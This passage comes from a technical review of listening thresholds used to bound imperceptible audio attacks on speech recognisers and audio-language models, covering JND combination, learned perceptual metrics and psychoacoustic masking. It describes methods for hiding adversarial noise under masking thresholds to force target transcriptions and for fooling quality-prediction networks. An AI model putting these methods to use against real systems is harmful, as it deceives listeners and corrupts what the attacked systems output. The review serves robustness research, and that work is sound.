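Moore and colleagues varied the level at random over a 12-decibel range, and the thresholds did not change, so their listeners must have relied on the shape of the spectrum. In the hearing-aid experiments, the level varied only from one trial to the next, so listeners could also compare the loudness of the band in the two sounds.

An attacker can't hide a boost in one band by turning down the whole recording. The limit should apply to the difference between bands, because raising one band by 2.5 decibels and lowering the next by 2.5 creates a 5-decibel step, even though each change is below 2.8 decibels.

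A listener without the original can also compare the levels of different frequencies, but has to know what the balance should be. Microphones and telephones alter that balance by much more than 3 decibels, so a listener could easily attribute a small boost in an unfamiliar recording to the equipment.

### Why thresholds rise for sentences

Listeners needed much larger boosts to notice a difference in sentences than in noise. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer found median thresholds for sentences of 6.3 decibels at 250 Hz, 6.7 at 1 kHz and 9.6 at 4 kHz. The 1 kHz threshold was almost three times the one for noise. When they boosted two neighbouring octaves together, the thresholds fell to 3.7 decibels for low frequencies, 3.8 for middle frequencies and 6.8 for high frequencies.

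Noise with a speech-like spectrum always has energy in every band, but the energy in a sentence shifts between bands. A vowel may have little energy at 4 kHz, and an "s" has little at 250 Hz. In a 1.6-second sentence, the boosted band may be prominent for only a fraction of the time. The sentence also changed from trial to trial, so listeners couldn't get used to one spectrum. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer suggest people might do better with longer speech.

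The thresholds for sentences are a poor basis for a strict limit. A quarter of the listeners had thresholds of 4.6 decibels or less at 1 kHz, well below the median. Someone who can replay a single vowel also hears something much closer to steady noise, for which the threshold was 2.8 decibels. The filters were less selective than intended and affected neighbouring frequencies. A narrower boost would probably be harder to hear, so the thresholds apply only to similarly wide bands.

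For the pair of high-frequency octaves, listeners may have been judging loudness rather than spectrum. A boost at the threshold for these octaves raised the level of the whole sentence by 1.2 decibels more than the threshold for overall level.

### Formants

Equalisation changes the height of peaks in the spectral envelope, while other operations move the peaks to new frequencies. In speech, these peaks are called formants and come from resonances in the throat and mouth. The lowest two largely determine which vowel people hear. Shifting all the formants up or down in frequency together mostly preserves the vowels but makes the speaker sound smaller or larger.

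He and colleagues measured a threshold for the average spacing between formants, using the same 20 listeners and Mandarin sentence as in their pitch experiment. They report thresholds of about 4.3% to 8.1%, but these percentages are uncertain. They tested nine sizes of change, from 2% to 10%, recorded the thresholds in "change levels", and converted them by treating each level as 1%. If the first level was a 2% change, the thresholds are one percentage point higher.

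These figures have the same weakness as those for pitch, since the threshold was the shift at which 85% of answers were "different". In the later rating experiment, a shift of about 8% changed ratings of how attractive, aggressive or flirtatious a voice sounded by 2.3 to 2.8 points on a seven-point scale, a larger effect than that of the corresponding pitch shift. A limit of 8% is therefore too large for a test in which a model should describe both speakers in the same way.

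Moving a single formant is easier to detect in an isolated vowel. Flanagan reported thresholds of about 3% to 5% for synthetic vowels in 1955, and Kewley-Port and Watson found about 1.5% with well-practised listeners in 1994. For a second formant at 1,500 Hz, 1.5% is about 22 Hz. If someone can replay the recording, 1.5% is a much safer limit than 8%. A shift that small is also less likely to turn one vowel into another.

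The listener's native language may also affect thresholds. *Auditory Perceptual Abilities Are Associated with Specific Auditory Experience* reports that native German speakers had lower formant thresholds than native Hebrew speakers for the vowels "ee" and "oo". German distinguishes more vowels than Hebrew, which could explain the difference. A limit set with speakers of one language would be risky to apply to recordings in another.

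### Reverberation

Many room studies report thresholds for clarity, or C50, instead of reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels after its source stops. C50 is the ratio, in decibels, of the energy that arrives in the first 50 milliseconds to the energy that arrives later. *Subjective Experience of Speech Depending on the Acoustic Treatment* cites a typical threshold of 1 decibel from ISO 3382-1, an international standard for measuring performance spaces. It also cites Bradley and Reich, who concluded that 3 decibels was more relevant for speech, and an earlier listening test in which people needed a difference of at least 2 decibels.

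If the sound fades at a steady rate, clarity can be converted to a reverberation time T in seconds:

C50 = 10 · log₁₀(10^(0.3/T) − 1)

A room with a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds has a clarity of 4.7 decibels. Increasing the reverberation time by 14%, to 0.57 seconds, lowers clarity by 1 decibel, and increasing it by about 50%, to 0.76 seconds, lowers clarity by 3 decibels. ISO 3382-1 also gives a threshold of 5% for early decay time, which estimates reverberation from the first part of the fade. The possible limits therefore range from 5% to about 50%, and the 5% limit is appropriate when a listener can compare two versions of a recording.

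These figures are not useful for a studio recording that has almost no reverberation. Five per cent of that reverberation is a tiny amount, so the limit would forbid any audible room sound and also a great deal that nobody could hear. A designer instead needs to know how loud the added reverberation has to be before people notice it.

Reverberation needs to be a separate operation in a transformation set, with its own limit rather than those for phase and equalisation. Møller and colleagues describe measurements by Johansen and Rubak in a room with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds. The reverberation's effect on phase was equivalent to that of more than 300 all-pass filters, and listening tests suggested that people could hear it with ordinary music.

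### Measured values

The thresholds below come from different tasks and correspond to different detection rates. Positive group delays mean energy arrives late, and negative ones mean it arrives early.

| Change | Sound and listeners | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group delay | Two filtered clicks compared with each other | about 2 ms on average; range 0.69–4.46 ms | Green, cited by Møller and colleagues |
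| Group delay | Clicks over headphones; 5 listeners | 1.6 ms | Flanagan and colleagues |
| Group delay | Impulse over headphones; 8 untrained listeners with normal hearing | 1.6 ms; 1.2 ms with the filter reversed in time | Møller and colleagues |
| Group delay | Pink impulse over headphones; 12 listeners with normal hearing | −0.56 and +0.64 ms | Liski and colleagues |
| Group delay | Castanets and synthetic hi-hat; same 12 listeners | −1.0 to −2.3 ms; +1.5 to +4.5 ms | Liski and colleagues |
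| Delay in one ear only | Pink noise over headphones; 8 untrained listeners with normal hearing | 35 microseconds | Møller and colleagues |
| Overall level | Speech-shaped noise; 38 listeners with hearing loss | 1.5 dB | Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer |
| Overall level | Sentences; 41 listeners with hearing loss | 2.0 dB | Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer |
| Boost in one band | Speech-shaped noise; 38 listeners with hearing loss | 2.8 dB; 4.5 dB in the lowest band | Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer |
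| Boost in one band | Sentences; 41 listeners with hearing loss | 6.3, 6.7 and 9.6 dB at 0.25, 1 and 4 kHz | Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer |
| Boost in one band | Broadband noise; 3 trained listeners with normal hearing | 2.1 dB at 1 kHz; 2.5 dB at 8 kHz | Moore and colleagues, cited by Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer |
| Height of one formant | Vowel; 5 listeners with normal hearing | 4 or 5 dB | Turner and Holte, cited by Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer |
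| Frequency of one formant | Isolated vowels; well-practised listeners | about 1.5% | Kewley-Port and Watson |
| Spacing of all formants | Mandarin sentence; 20 listeners with no reported hearing disorder | about 4.3–8.1% | He and colleagues |
| Clarity (C50) | Performance spaces; typical value for listeners in general | 1 dB | ISO 3382-1, cited in *Subjective Experience of Speech Depending on the Acoustic Treatment* |
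| Clarity (C50) | Speech in rooms | 3 dB | Bradley and Reich, cited in *Subjective Experience of Speech Depending on the Acoustic Treatment* |

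## Combining the thresholds into one bounded set of transformations

If each transformation is limited separately to one just-noticeable difference (JND), an attacker can raise a recording's pitch, speed it up, make it louder and boost part of its spectrum, each by one JND. A listener hears all these changes at once, and together they are much easier to notice than any one alone. A transformation set therefore has to limit the total change as well as each separate one.

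To build such a set, a designer chooses the operations, converts their parameters to JND units, limits the total, and checks the result with listeners. Nobody seems to have published a set built entirely this way, so this method is a proposal that combines known parts. Published sets usually take their ranges from a general idea of what people notice. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026), which examines how audio encoders respond to altered sounds, treats pitch shifts of one or two semitones and tempo changes of 10% as mild. It bases the boundary between mild and severe pitch shifts on "general perceptual tendencies". This boundary suits the paper's purpose, but even one semitone is about six times the 17 cents that a careful listener may notice in a steady vowel.

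### Why sample-by-sample distance cannot set the limit

The simplest measure of total change, which is how much is left after subtracting the original recording from the altered one, fails even for a single small pitch shift.

Raising a steady 200 Hz tone by 1%, to 202 Hz, makes it gain two cycles on the original every second, so after 0.25 seconds the two tones are half a cycle out of step. The difference between them then has twice the amplitude of the original, as it does when a 500 Hz tone is delayed by one millisecond. After 0.5 seconds the tones are back in step and the difference is briefly zero.

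When the tones differ in phase by φ, the difference between them has 2(1 − cos φ) times the energy of the original tone. Over a longer stretch, φ passes through many full cycles and cos φ averages to zero, so the difference has twice the tone's energy. The signal-to-difference ratio is then 10 · log₁₀(1/2), or about −3 dB. Relative to the recording, the difference peaks at about 70 times the amplitude of Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation.

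Raising the tone by an octave also gives −3 dB, so a limit loose enough to allow the 1% shift would also allow the octave. The ratio also depends on the length of the clip. Over the first 50 milliseconds, the same 1% shift gives about +9 dB, because the tones have had little time to drift out of phase. Aligning the recordings first doesn't help, since two tones of different frequency cannot stay in phase.

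### From parameters to JND units

Each operation in the set needs a measured threshold, and different operations should change different properties of the sound. The set has to exclude reverberation added to a studio recording because that operation lacks a suitable threshold. Playing the samples faster changes tempo and pitch together, so separate tempo and pitch operations are easier to limit. Overall level and a boost in one frequency band also overlap, because boosting every band by 1 dB only makes the recording louder. The designer can separate them by restoring the overall level after each boost.

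The designer then divides the size of each change by its threshold. If the threshold for tempo is 5%, a 2% change is about 0.4 JND units. Tempo and pitch changes are best measured as logarithms of ratios, as cents already are, so that speeding a recording up and then slowing it down by the same number of units restores the original speed.

The thresholds must all correspond to the same d′, or a one-unit change in pitch will be more audible than a one-unit change in tempo. A d′ of 1 is convenient (76% correct in a two-interval test). A three-interval, two-down, one-up staircase gives a threshold at a d′ of about 1.27, so the designer would divide that threshold by 1.27.

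The most sensitive listener may differ from one operation to the next, so taking the lowest threshold for each operation gives a set that is stricter than any single listener in the sample would require. This choice is reasonable for a strict limit, but the designer should report it.

The following set consists of cautious round values from the published thresholds, each treated as d′ = 1. The last column gives the size of each change when all five are equally large and their total is one unit.

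| Operation | One JND unit | Size when five equal changes total one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch shift | 17 cents | 7.6 cents |
| Tempo | 5% | 2.2% |
| Peak group delay | 0.5 ms | 0.22 ms |
| Overall level | 1 dB | 0.45 dB |
| Boost in one band | 2.8 dB | 1.25 dB |

### Why one JND for each operation is too much

Suppose a recording contains five changes, each with d′ = 1 on its own, and the listener's impressions of them vary independently. If the listener adds the five impressions, the average difference between the original and altered versions is five times as large as for one change. The random variation grows only by a factor of √5, because independent errors partly cancel, so the combined d′ is 5/√5 = √5, or about 2.24. Jones's *Tutorial on cue combination* gives the same rule: combining N equally informative cues improves sensitivity by a factor of up to √N.

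For changes of different sizes, the rule is:

total d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

A d′ of 2.24 means about 94% correct in a two-interval test, so a set that allows one JND of each operation would contain recordings that listeners could pick out almost every time. With ten operations, the combined d′ would be 3.16, and listeners would be right nearly 99% of the time.

To keep the total at or below 1, five equal changes can each be at most 1/√5, or about 0.45 JND units, and ten can each be at most about 0.32.

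Changes of different sizes can count toward the same total. A pitch shift of 10 cents is 0.59 units, a 2% increase in tempo is 0.41, a 0.5 dB increase in level is 0.5 and a group delay of 0.2 milliseconds is 0.4. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.96, which is just inside the limit. Adding a 1 dB boost in one band (0.36 units) raises the total to 1.02, which is just outside it.

Listeners would still be right 76% of the time at a total of 1, so a designer who wants changes that people rarely hear needs a smaller total. Listeners would be right about 64% of the time at 0.5 and about 56% at 0.2.

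### Do listeners combine changes this way?

Zagorski (1975), in *Perceptual independence of pitch and loudness in a signal detection experiment*, tested the rule directly for pitch and level. Two students heard a 1,000 Hz tone against background noise. In one of two short intervals, the tone became 2 dB louder, rose slightly in frequency, or did both, and the students had to say which interval contained the change. One student also did the test with a second, smaller frequency change.

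| Listener and frequency change | Level only | Frequency only | Both | Rule predicts for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First listener, 11.5 Hz | 87% | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Second listener, 5 Hz | 76% | 74% | 87% | 83% |
| Second listener, 3.5 Hz | 79% | 67% | 85% | 82% |

Each prediction comes from applying the rule to the two single-change scores in that row. (Zagorski printed 88% for the second row, but the fitted scores beside it give 83%.) Both listeners' combined d′ was 13% to 19% higher than the rule predicts, so a limit based on the rule would have been slightly too loose for them.

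Zagorski favoured another explanation, in which the listener judges pitch and loudness separately, answers correctly if they notice either change, and otherwise guesses. If the listener notices one change with probability p and the other with probability q, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). This model predicts about 96%, 88% and 86% for the three rows, closer to the actual scores.

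The two rules differ most when there are many small changes. For five changes of 0.45 units each, the root-sum-of-squares rule predicts 76% correct, but separate decisions would give 88%. With separate decisions, each change would have to shrink to about 0.24 units to bring the result back to 76%.

There are good reasons not to adopt the stricter rule outright. It assumes that listeners never think they hear a change that isn't there, which Zagorski accepts other experiments have refuted. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* also describes separate decisions as a weak way of combining cues, whose benefit depends on how steep the psychometric function is.

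Zagorski's scores also fit the first approach if the impressions of pitch and loudness are not independent. If their random errors have a correlation ρ, the formula for two changes becomes:

total d′² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρ · d′₁ · d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation between about −0.2 and −0.3 would account for all three rows. Zagorski mentions this kind of explanation but considers it unlikely because the separate-decisions model already fits well. With only two listeners, this explanation is hard to rule out.

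Correlation would make some combinations easier to hear than others. With ρ = −0.3 and each change at d′ = 1, raising both pitch and level would give a total d′ of 1.69, while raising the pitch and lowering the level would give 1.24. The simple rule gives 1.41 for both. An attacker would benefit from the second combination, and a designer who checks only the first would miss this.

A flight-simulation experiment also supports the root-sum-of-squares rule, though less directly. *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments* measured thresholds for changes in sound, in motion and in both, and fitted a formula whose exponent is 2 if the changes combine by that rule and 1 if they simply add. The best-fitting exponent was 2.1, which would allow five equal changes of 0.46 units each instead of 0.45. But sound and motion involve different senses, and changes within one sound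 may interact more.

In *Intra-auditory integration between pitch and loudness in humans*, Koh, Kwon and colleagues (2018) asked ten volunteers to press on sensors with a constant force while a tone's frequency, intensity or both indicated their error. Having both cues improved performance about as much as the rule for independent cues predicts. At one of four difficulty levels, their force varied less than predicted (p = 0.037), but one such result in four comparisons could easily be chance. Keeping a steady force is also a different task from noticing an altered recording.

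The other assumption is that d′ grows in proportion to the size of a change, so that a change of 0.45 units has a d′ of 0.45. For the second of Zagorski's listeners, a 3.5 Hz change gave a d′ of 0.62 and a 5 Hz change gave 0.93, so d′ rose by a factor of 1.5 when the change grew by a factor of 1.43. This is close to proportional, but it is only a rough check because the data come from one person and cover a narrow range.

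Listeners' predicted accuracy depends on how d′ grows with the size of a change. If d′ grew as the 0.7th power of size, five changes of 0.45 units would have a combined d′ of 1.27, and listeners would be right 82% of the time. If it grew as the 1.5th power, they would be right 68% of the time. Measuring thresholds near the size that the set will allow reduces this uncertainty.

### Choosing the shape of the limit

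The simplest limit is a box, in which each operation has its own maximum regardless of the others. Another option is to measure the size of each change in JNDs and limit the square root of the sum of their squares to 1. This gives an ellipsoid, which becomes a sphere when every axis is in JND units. A stricter option limits the sum of the sizes to 1, which covers the case where several operations change the same property and their effects add.

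The table compares these limits for five operations. Its last two columns show how often listeners would answer correctly in a two-interval test at the largest equal changes, first under the root-sum-of-squares rule and then if they make separate decisions.

| Limit | Largest single change | Largest five equal changes | Correct, root sum of squares | Correct, separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
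| Box, 1 unit each | 1 | 1 each | 94% | 99% |
| Small box, 0.45 units each | 0.45 | 0.45 each | 76% | 88% |
| Ellipsoid, total of 1 | 1 | 0.45 each | 76% | 88% |
| Plain sum of 1 | 1 | 0.2 each | 62% | 72% |

With five operations, only 16% of the large box's volume falls inside the ellipsoid, and with ten, only about 0.25% does. The rest lies toward the box's corners. If a tester picked settings at random from a ten-operation box, nearly all of them would exceed a total of one JND.

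Shrinking the box until its corners touch the ellipsoid solves that problem but excludes many changes that are equally hard to hear. The smaller box fills only about 11% of the five-operation ellipsoid's volume. It excludes, for example, a pitch shift of one unit with nothing else changed, and a model might fail on a recording altered in that way.

The ellipsoid is the best general choice and is easy to enforce. If a setting has a total of 1.3, dividing each of its five values by 1.3 brings it to the ellipsoid's edge. The plain sum is worth using when the operations overlap or when the claim of inaudibility has to hold under Zagorski's less favourable model.

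### Settings that change over time

If a pitch shift starts halfway through a word, the first half gives even a listener without the original something to compare.

In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) show that people can easily hear such changes when they are large enough. They altered 100 speech clips in nine ways, including pitch, speed and volume, making the property rise or fall suddenly or gradually. Six annotators heard altered clips one at a time, without the originals, and said whether the named property increased or decreased. They were right 94% of the time on average, 100% for volume and 85% for pitch. Ryu and Yanaka didn't base the sizes of the changes on thresholds, so these scores don't give a limit, but the same method with much smaller changes could supply one.

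The five audio-language models that Ryu and Yanaka tested scored close to 50%, the level of guessing. For volume and noise, however, a simple classifier could recover the direction of change from the models' internal activity, so the information was present but the models did not use it in their answers.

Allowing a new setting every 0.05 seconds would give five operations 300 values in a three-second recording. If each had a d′ of 1 on its own and the listener combined them perfectly, the total d′ would be about 17, so each value would have to stay below 0.06 units to keep the total below about 1. People combine long sequences less efficiently. When they judge a series of tones, d′ tends to grow closer to the cube root of the number of tones than to the square root expected from perfect combination. Most thresholds were also measured using changes to a whole sound, and a pitch shift lasting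 0.05 seconds is probably harder to hear.

Very fast changes are a separate problem. If the level may move by up to 1 dB and can take a new value at every sample, an attacker could raise or lower each sample independently by up to about 11%. This gives the attacker almost as much freedom as an additive perturbation would. Listeners would hear the result as noise or roughness, even though the level stays within the 1 dB range.

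A practical solution is to describe each parameter's change over time with two or three numbers, such as its values at the start and end of the recording. The limit should apply to the value at every moment and to the difference between neighbouring moments. The steady-sound threshold is the safer guide for a sudden pitch change inside a held vowel, but drifts need their own thresholds.

### The order of operations

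Some operations, such as making a recording louder and applying a fixed filter, give the same result in either order. For a pitch shift and a filter, the order can matter. If the designer boosts the region around 1,000 Hz and then applies a 1% upward pitch shift that also moves the spectral envelope, the boost ends up around 1,010 Hz. If the boost comes second, it stays around 1,000 Hz.

Differences like this are tiny when both changes are near their thresholds, so one fixed order is usually enough. Five operations have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Testing all of them would mostly produce nearly identical recordings.

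Order matters more when an operation depends on the loudness or detail of the sound, as compression does. For example, an MP3 encoder processes hiss added before compression but not hiss added afterwards. A set that includes compression should allow several realistic orders, such as room, microphone and then telephone line, and the designer should check each by ear.

The limit must also apply to the final result, because an attacker who runs a permitted 17-cent shift three times moves the pitch by 51 cents, or three JND units. Where possible, the software should make the pitch and tempo changes in a single pass, since every extra pass can add roughness.

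### Checking the limit by ear

A listening test can correct the formula's predictions. The designer picks settings on the surface of the ellipsoid, where listeners should be right 76% of the time in a two-interval test. These should include single operations at full strength, equal combinations, and combinations with opposite signs, since correlated impressions would make some combinations easier to hear. Pitch changes are easiest to hear in steady vowels, and group delay changes in isolated clicks or the burst of a "t", so the test should include these sounds.

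If listeners are right in 170 of 200 trials (85%), d′ is about 1.47. If d′ is proportional to size, multiplying every limit by 1/1.47, or 0.68, should bring the total d′ back to 1. The designer then needs to confirm this with new trials, preferably using different recordings. If only one combination is too audible, tightening the limit in that direction will remove fewer harmless settings than shrinking the whole set.

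The settings that cause a model to fail need a separate test. A search for failures may lead to an unusual corner of the set where the software produces artefacts, and a random sample of the edge could easily miss that corner.

### A learned alternative: DPAM

A designer could train a neural network to predict whether people will hear a difference, instead of choosing operations and adding up their thresholds. *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) presents a metric trained this way, usually called DPAM.

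Listeners recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk heard pairs of speech recordings about 2.5 seconds long and said whether the two were exactly the same or different. The alterations covered background noise, reverberation, compression, equalisation, and faults such as pops and missing samples. Some pairs combined several alterations in random order, because a telephone call and a recording played in a room pick up distortions in different sequences.

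After each answer, the software estimated the strength at which that listener would say "different" half the time and played the next pair near that strength. Each session had 30 comparisons, six of them with obvious differences to catch people who weren't paying attention. Manocha and colleagues kept 1,812 of 2,000 sessions and collected about 55,000 answers.

The nearly even split between "same" and "different" answers is weaker evidence that the procedure found the JND than the researchers suggest. The software pushed answers toward an even split by making the next change larger when a listener had said "same" too often and smaller when they had said "different" too often. The researchers also discarded people who kept giving one answer. They describe no identical pairs, so the result is a 50% point that partly reflects people's willingness to say "different", and it does not translate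 directly into d′.

The network processes each recording through 14 layers. The distance between recordings x and x′ is the weighted difference between their outputs, summed over the layers:

D(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / TₗCₗ) · ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x′))‖₁

Here Fₗ(x) is the output of layer l, which has Tₗ time steps and Cₗ channels, and wₗ holds one weight per channel. The symbol ⊙ multiplies channel by channel, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values. A small second network converts D into a prediction of "same" or "different", and training adjusts both networks to match the listeners' answers. Random silences of 0.25 seconds at the start or end of the training recordings train DPAM to ignore a simple delay, which would change a sample-by-sample distance.

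DPAM did best on subtle differences. In one test with slight changes at high frequencies, listeners heard a reference and two other versions and chose the one closer to the reference. DPAM matched their choice 88% of the time, while PESQ, an older quality measure, matched it 38%. But on artificial examples made with DPAM's own set of distortions, DPAM matched listeners' choices 72% of the time and PESQ 86%. Training on barely audible changes apparently did little to help DPAM rank obvious ones.

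A designer could require DPAM to predict "same" for every altered recording. This would take account of the particular recording, which a fixed threshold ignores, and would cover combinations of transformations without assuming independence. The main obstacle is that DPAM's training data contained no pitch shifts or tempo changes, so its output would be an extrapolation for two of the most important operations in the set.

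*CDPAM* (Manocha, Jin and colleagues, 2021), the successor to DPAM, added about 30,000 judgments of which of two recordings is closer to a third. It also trained the network on artificial examples to separate what a recording contains from how it sounds. CDPAM's rank correlation with quality ratings of speech cleaned of reverberation was 0.93, compared with 0.45 for DPAM. But on the subtle high-frequency comparisons, it agreed with listeners 76% of the time, less often than DPAM.

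CDPAM is therefore a better general measure, but not clearly better at detecting changes near the JND. Its training also applied random gain to make the metric less sensitive to level. That helps when comparing sound quality, but it makes it doubtful that CDPAM can predict whether someone would notice a 1 dB change.

On altered music, Liu and colleagues found that its rank correlation with listeners' choices was only 0.22, compared with 0.65 for their own metric, PAMT. They then trained music classifiers on attacks that could alter a recording in any way that kept it within a certain PAMT distance of the original. Under the strongest attacks they tried, a genre classifier trained this way was right 46.5% of the time, compared with 33% for one trained with an ordinary sample-based limit.

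PAMT is unsuitable as a JND limit, though, because it is trained to place a recording and its altered version close together, and the alterations include pitch shifts of up to five semitones. The network therefore learns to treat some obvious changes as small.

### When an attacker optimises against the metric

A metric that agrees with listeners on ordinary distortions may still fail on sounds designed to fool it. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on DPAM, but in *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) attacked a related network that predicts speech quality on a scale from one to five.

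They started with 30 clean speech clips and searched for versions that sounded as bad as possible but kept a high predicted score. They altered either the samples themselves or one of two compressed representations from which another network rebuilt the speech. All three approaches produced badly degraded speech with scores close to the target. When they altered the samples directly, the first step added strong white noise and the score fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise until the score recovered, but PESQ stayed low.

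Random noise lowered both the UTMOS score and PESQ, as it should, so an evaluation with random noise would have missed the problem. Huang and Toda describe the damage to the degraded clips as severe, but they judged it by PESQ and their own listening and did not include the clips in their formal listening test.

DPAM may be harder to fool than UTMOS because it compares a recording with the original, while UTMOS scores the recording alone. But an attacker who can choose any recording within a certain DPAM distance will still tend to find one where the network underestimates how audible the change is. If the attacker can set every sample, there are thousands of directions in which to search for such an error.

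A set with five parameters has far fewer settings where an error could go unnoticed, and listeners can test a good share of its boundary. DPAM is more useful as a second test. The designer can reject any setting that DPAM scores as clearly different, but a score indicating no difference isn't enough reason to accept one.

### Why PESQ and STOI answer a different question

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a former international standard for telephone speech. It aligns an altered recording with the original, compares them and predicts how people would rate the quality, from −0.5 to 4.5. Researchers often use it in place of a listening test. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) shaped their perturbations so that the speech would mask them, and the average PESQ score rose from 3.3 to 4.0 even though the perturbations became stronger. *Adversarial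 Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) counts scores above 4.0 as high quality.

A change can be audible even when the audio is rated as high quality. A slight hiss may barely affect someone's opinion of a telephone call, yet the same person could pick out the noisy version every time in a direct comparison. Szurley and Kolter suggest that a listener would hear no difference at PESQ scores near 4.5. This is plausible, but they did not test it with listeners, and PESQ's poor result on subtle high-frequency changes is a reason to doubt it.

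PESQ is better at ranking obvious damage. In Huang and Toda's listening test, 14 people rated original, noisy and attacked clips, and PESQ scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings of individual clips. Those clips ranged from natural speech to heavy noise, so the test provides little evidence about changes near a threshold.

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how well people can understand altered speech, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. It is even less informative about whether listeners can detect the alteration. In the CDPAM study's test of noise removal, the untreated recordings scored 91.5 out of 100 on STOI, but the noise was easy to hear and listeners rated the recordings' quality at only 2.6 out of 5.

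## Limiting added noise by masking

The main alternative to a transformation set is to let an attacker add any signal to a recording, sample by sample, as long as the recording itself hides it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. The masking threshold is the level below which the existing sound hides an added one at a given time and frequency. MP3 encoders use masking to discard details that listeners won't miss, so researchers could hide adversarial noise with a calculation that engineers had already refined for music files. Unlike a fixed cap on each sample, a masking limit allows much more noise under a loud vowel than in a pause.

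### Calculating the threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Qin, Carlini and colleagues, contains a compact version of the calculation. The first step splits the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, which at 16 kHz last 128 milliseconds each and start every 32 milliseconds. A Fourier transform of each window then gives the level in each of 1,025 frequency bins, about 8 Hz apart. An audio file doesn't specify playback volume, so the calculation shifts all the levels to make the loudest bin 96 dB.

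The next step is to find the maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. A masker has to be at least as loud as the bins on either side of it, loud enough to hear in silence, and the loudest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides most of the hearing range into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies. A frequency f in hertz has the position:

b = 13 · arctan(0.76f/1000) + 3.5 · arctan((f/7500)²)

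One Bark covers about 100 Hz near 200 Hz, but about 700 Hz near 4,000 Hz.

Each masker hides sounds on both sides of its own frequency. If its level is L (including the energy in the two neighbouring bins) and its position is b, the threshold it produces at a distance of Δ Bark is:

T = L − 6.025 − 0.275 · b − slope · |Δ|

The masking threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies, regardless of the masker's level. For a masker whose level L is above 40 dB, the threshold falls by 27 − 0.37 · (L − 40) dB per Bark towards higher frequencies, so a louder masker hides sounds further above its own frequency.

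Some sounds are too faint to hear even in silence. The model approximates this threshold in quiet, Q, with a formula in which F is the frequency in kilohertz:

Q = 3.64 · F^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6 · (F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · F⁴

Finally, the calculation converts the thresholds from decibels to power, adds them, and converts the sum back:

θ = 10 · log₁₀(10^(Q/10) + 10^(T₁/10) + 10^(T₂/10) + …)

The perturbation's level is shifted by the same number of decibels as the recording's. The perturbation meets the limit if its shifted level is no higher than θ in every bin of every window, which amounts to about 32,000 limits per second of audio.

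An example masker at 1,000 Hz (8.51 Bark) has a level of 80 dB, 16 dB below the loudest bin in its window. Its threshold at its own frequency is 80 − 6.025 − 0.275 · 8.51, or 71.6 dB. The threshold falls by 27 − 0.37 · 40, or 12.2 dB, per Bark towards higher frequencies. The table gives the resulting limit at six frequencies, ignoring any other maskers in the window.

| Frequency | Distance from masker | Threshold from masker | Threshold in quiet | Combined limit |
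|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | −3.8 Bark | −30.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| 800 Hz | −1.4 Bark | 34.7 dB | 4.2 dB | 34.7 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 71.6 dB | 3.4 dB | 71.6 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | +1.2 Bark | 57.1 dB | 2.7 dB | 57.1 dB |
| 1,500 Hz | +2.7 Bark | 38.8 dB | 1.7 dB | 38.8 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | +4.6 Bark | 15.6 dB | −0.3 dB | 15.7 dB |

An added tone of 50 dB would be within the limit at 1,200 Hz but about 15 dB over it at 800 Hz. The masker's level strongly affects the limit at higher frequencies. Lowering the masker from 80 dB to 60 dB would reduce the limit at 1,500 Hz from 38.8 dB to 3.5 dB. A real vowel contains many maskers, and where two of them produce equal thresholds, the combined limit is 3 dB higher than either threshold alone.

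A masking limit and a transformation set allow very different changes. Even with a 1% pitch shift, the difference between the original and shifted audio can be 6 dB stronger than the harmonic that moved. At 1,000 Hz, the masking limit requires that difference to be about 8 dB weaker than the harmonic, so it rules out the shift. A transformation set made up of changes in pitch, tempo and level excludes noise hidden under a vowel, which the masking limit allows. A model could therefore pass a test under one limit and fail under the other.

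### The first masked attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues took their thresholds from MP3 compression. They tried to make Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser popular with researchers, transcribe a phrase of their choice.

Keeping the noise strictly below the masking threshold made the attack much harder, so the researchers allowed the noise to exceed it by a set amount. With a fixed amount of computing, Kaldi's word error rate, measured against the target phrase, was 2% when the attack ignored masking, 36% with an allowance of 20 dB, and 138% with no allowance. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. With longer searches, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded at allowances of 0, 20 and 40 dB.

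An allowance of 20 dB permits 100 times the noise power that the model predicts listeners will miss. Even with no allowance, some of the noise exceeded the threshold, partly because changing one frequency bin also changes its neighbours. In speech, the excess averaged about 3 dB per bin with no allowance, 5.5 dB with the 20 dB allowance, and 10 dB for the attack that ignored masking.

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and altered speech with almost identical error rates (12.59% and 12.61%), and nobody made out the hidden phrase. In the second, 30 people rated versions of nine clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. They nearly always scored the original at 100 and usually rated the attacked versions lower. The masked attacks often scored above 80 for only one clip, which was birdsong.

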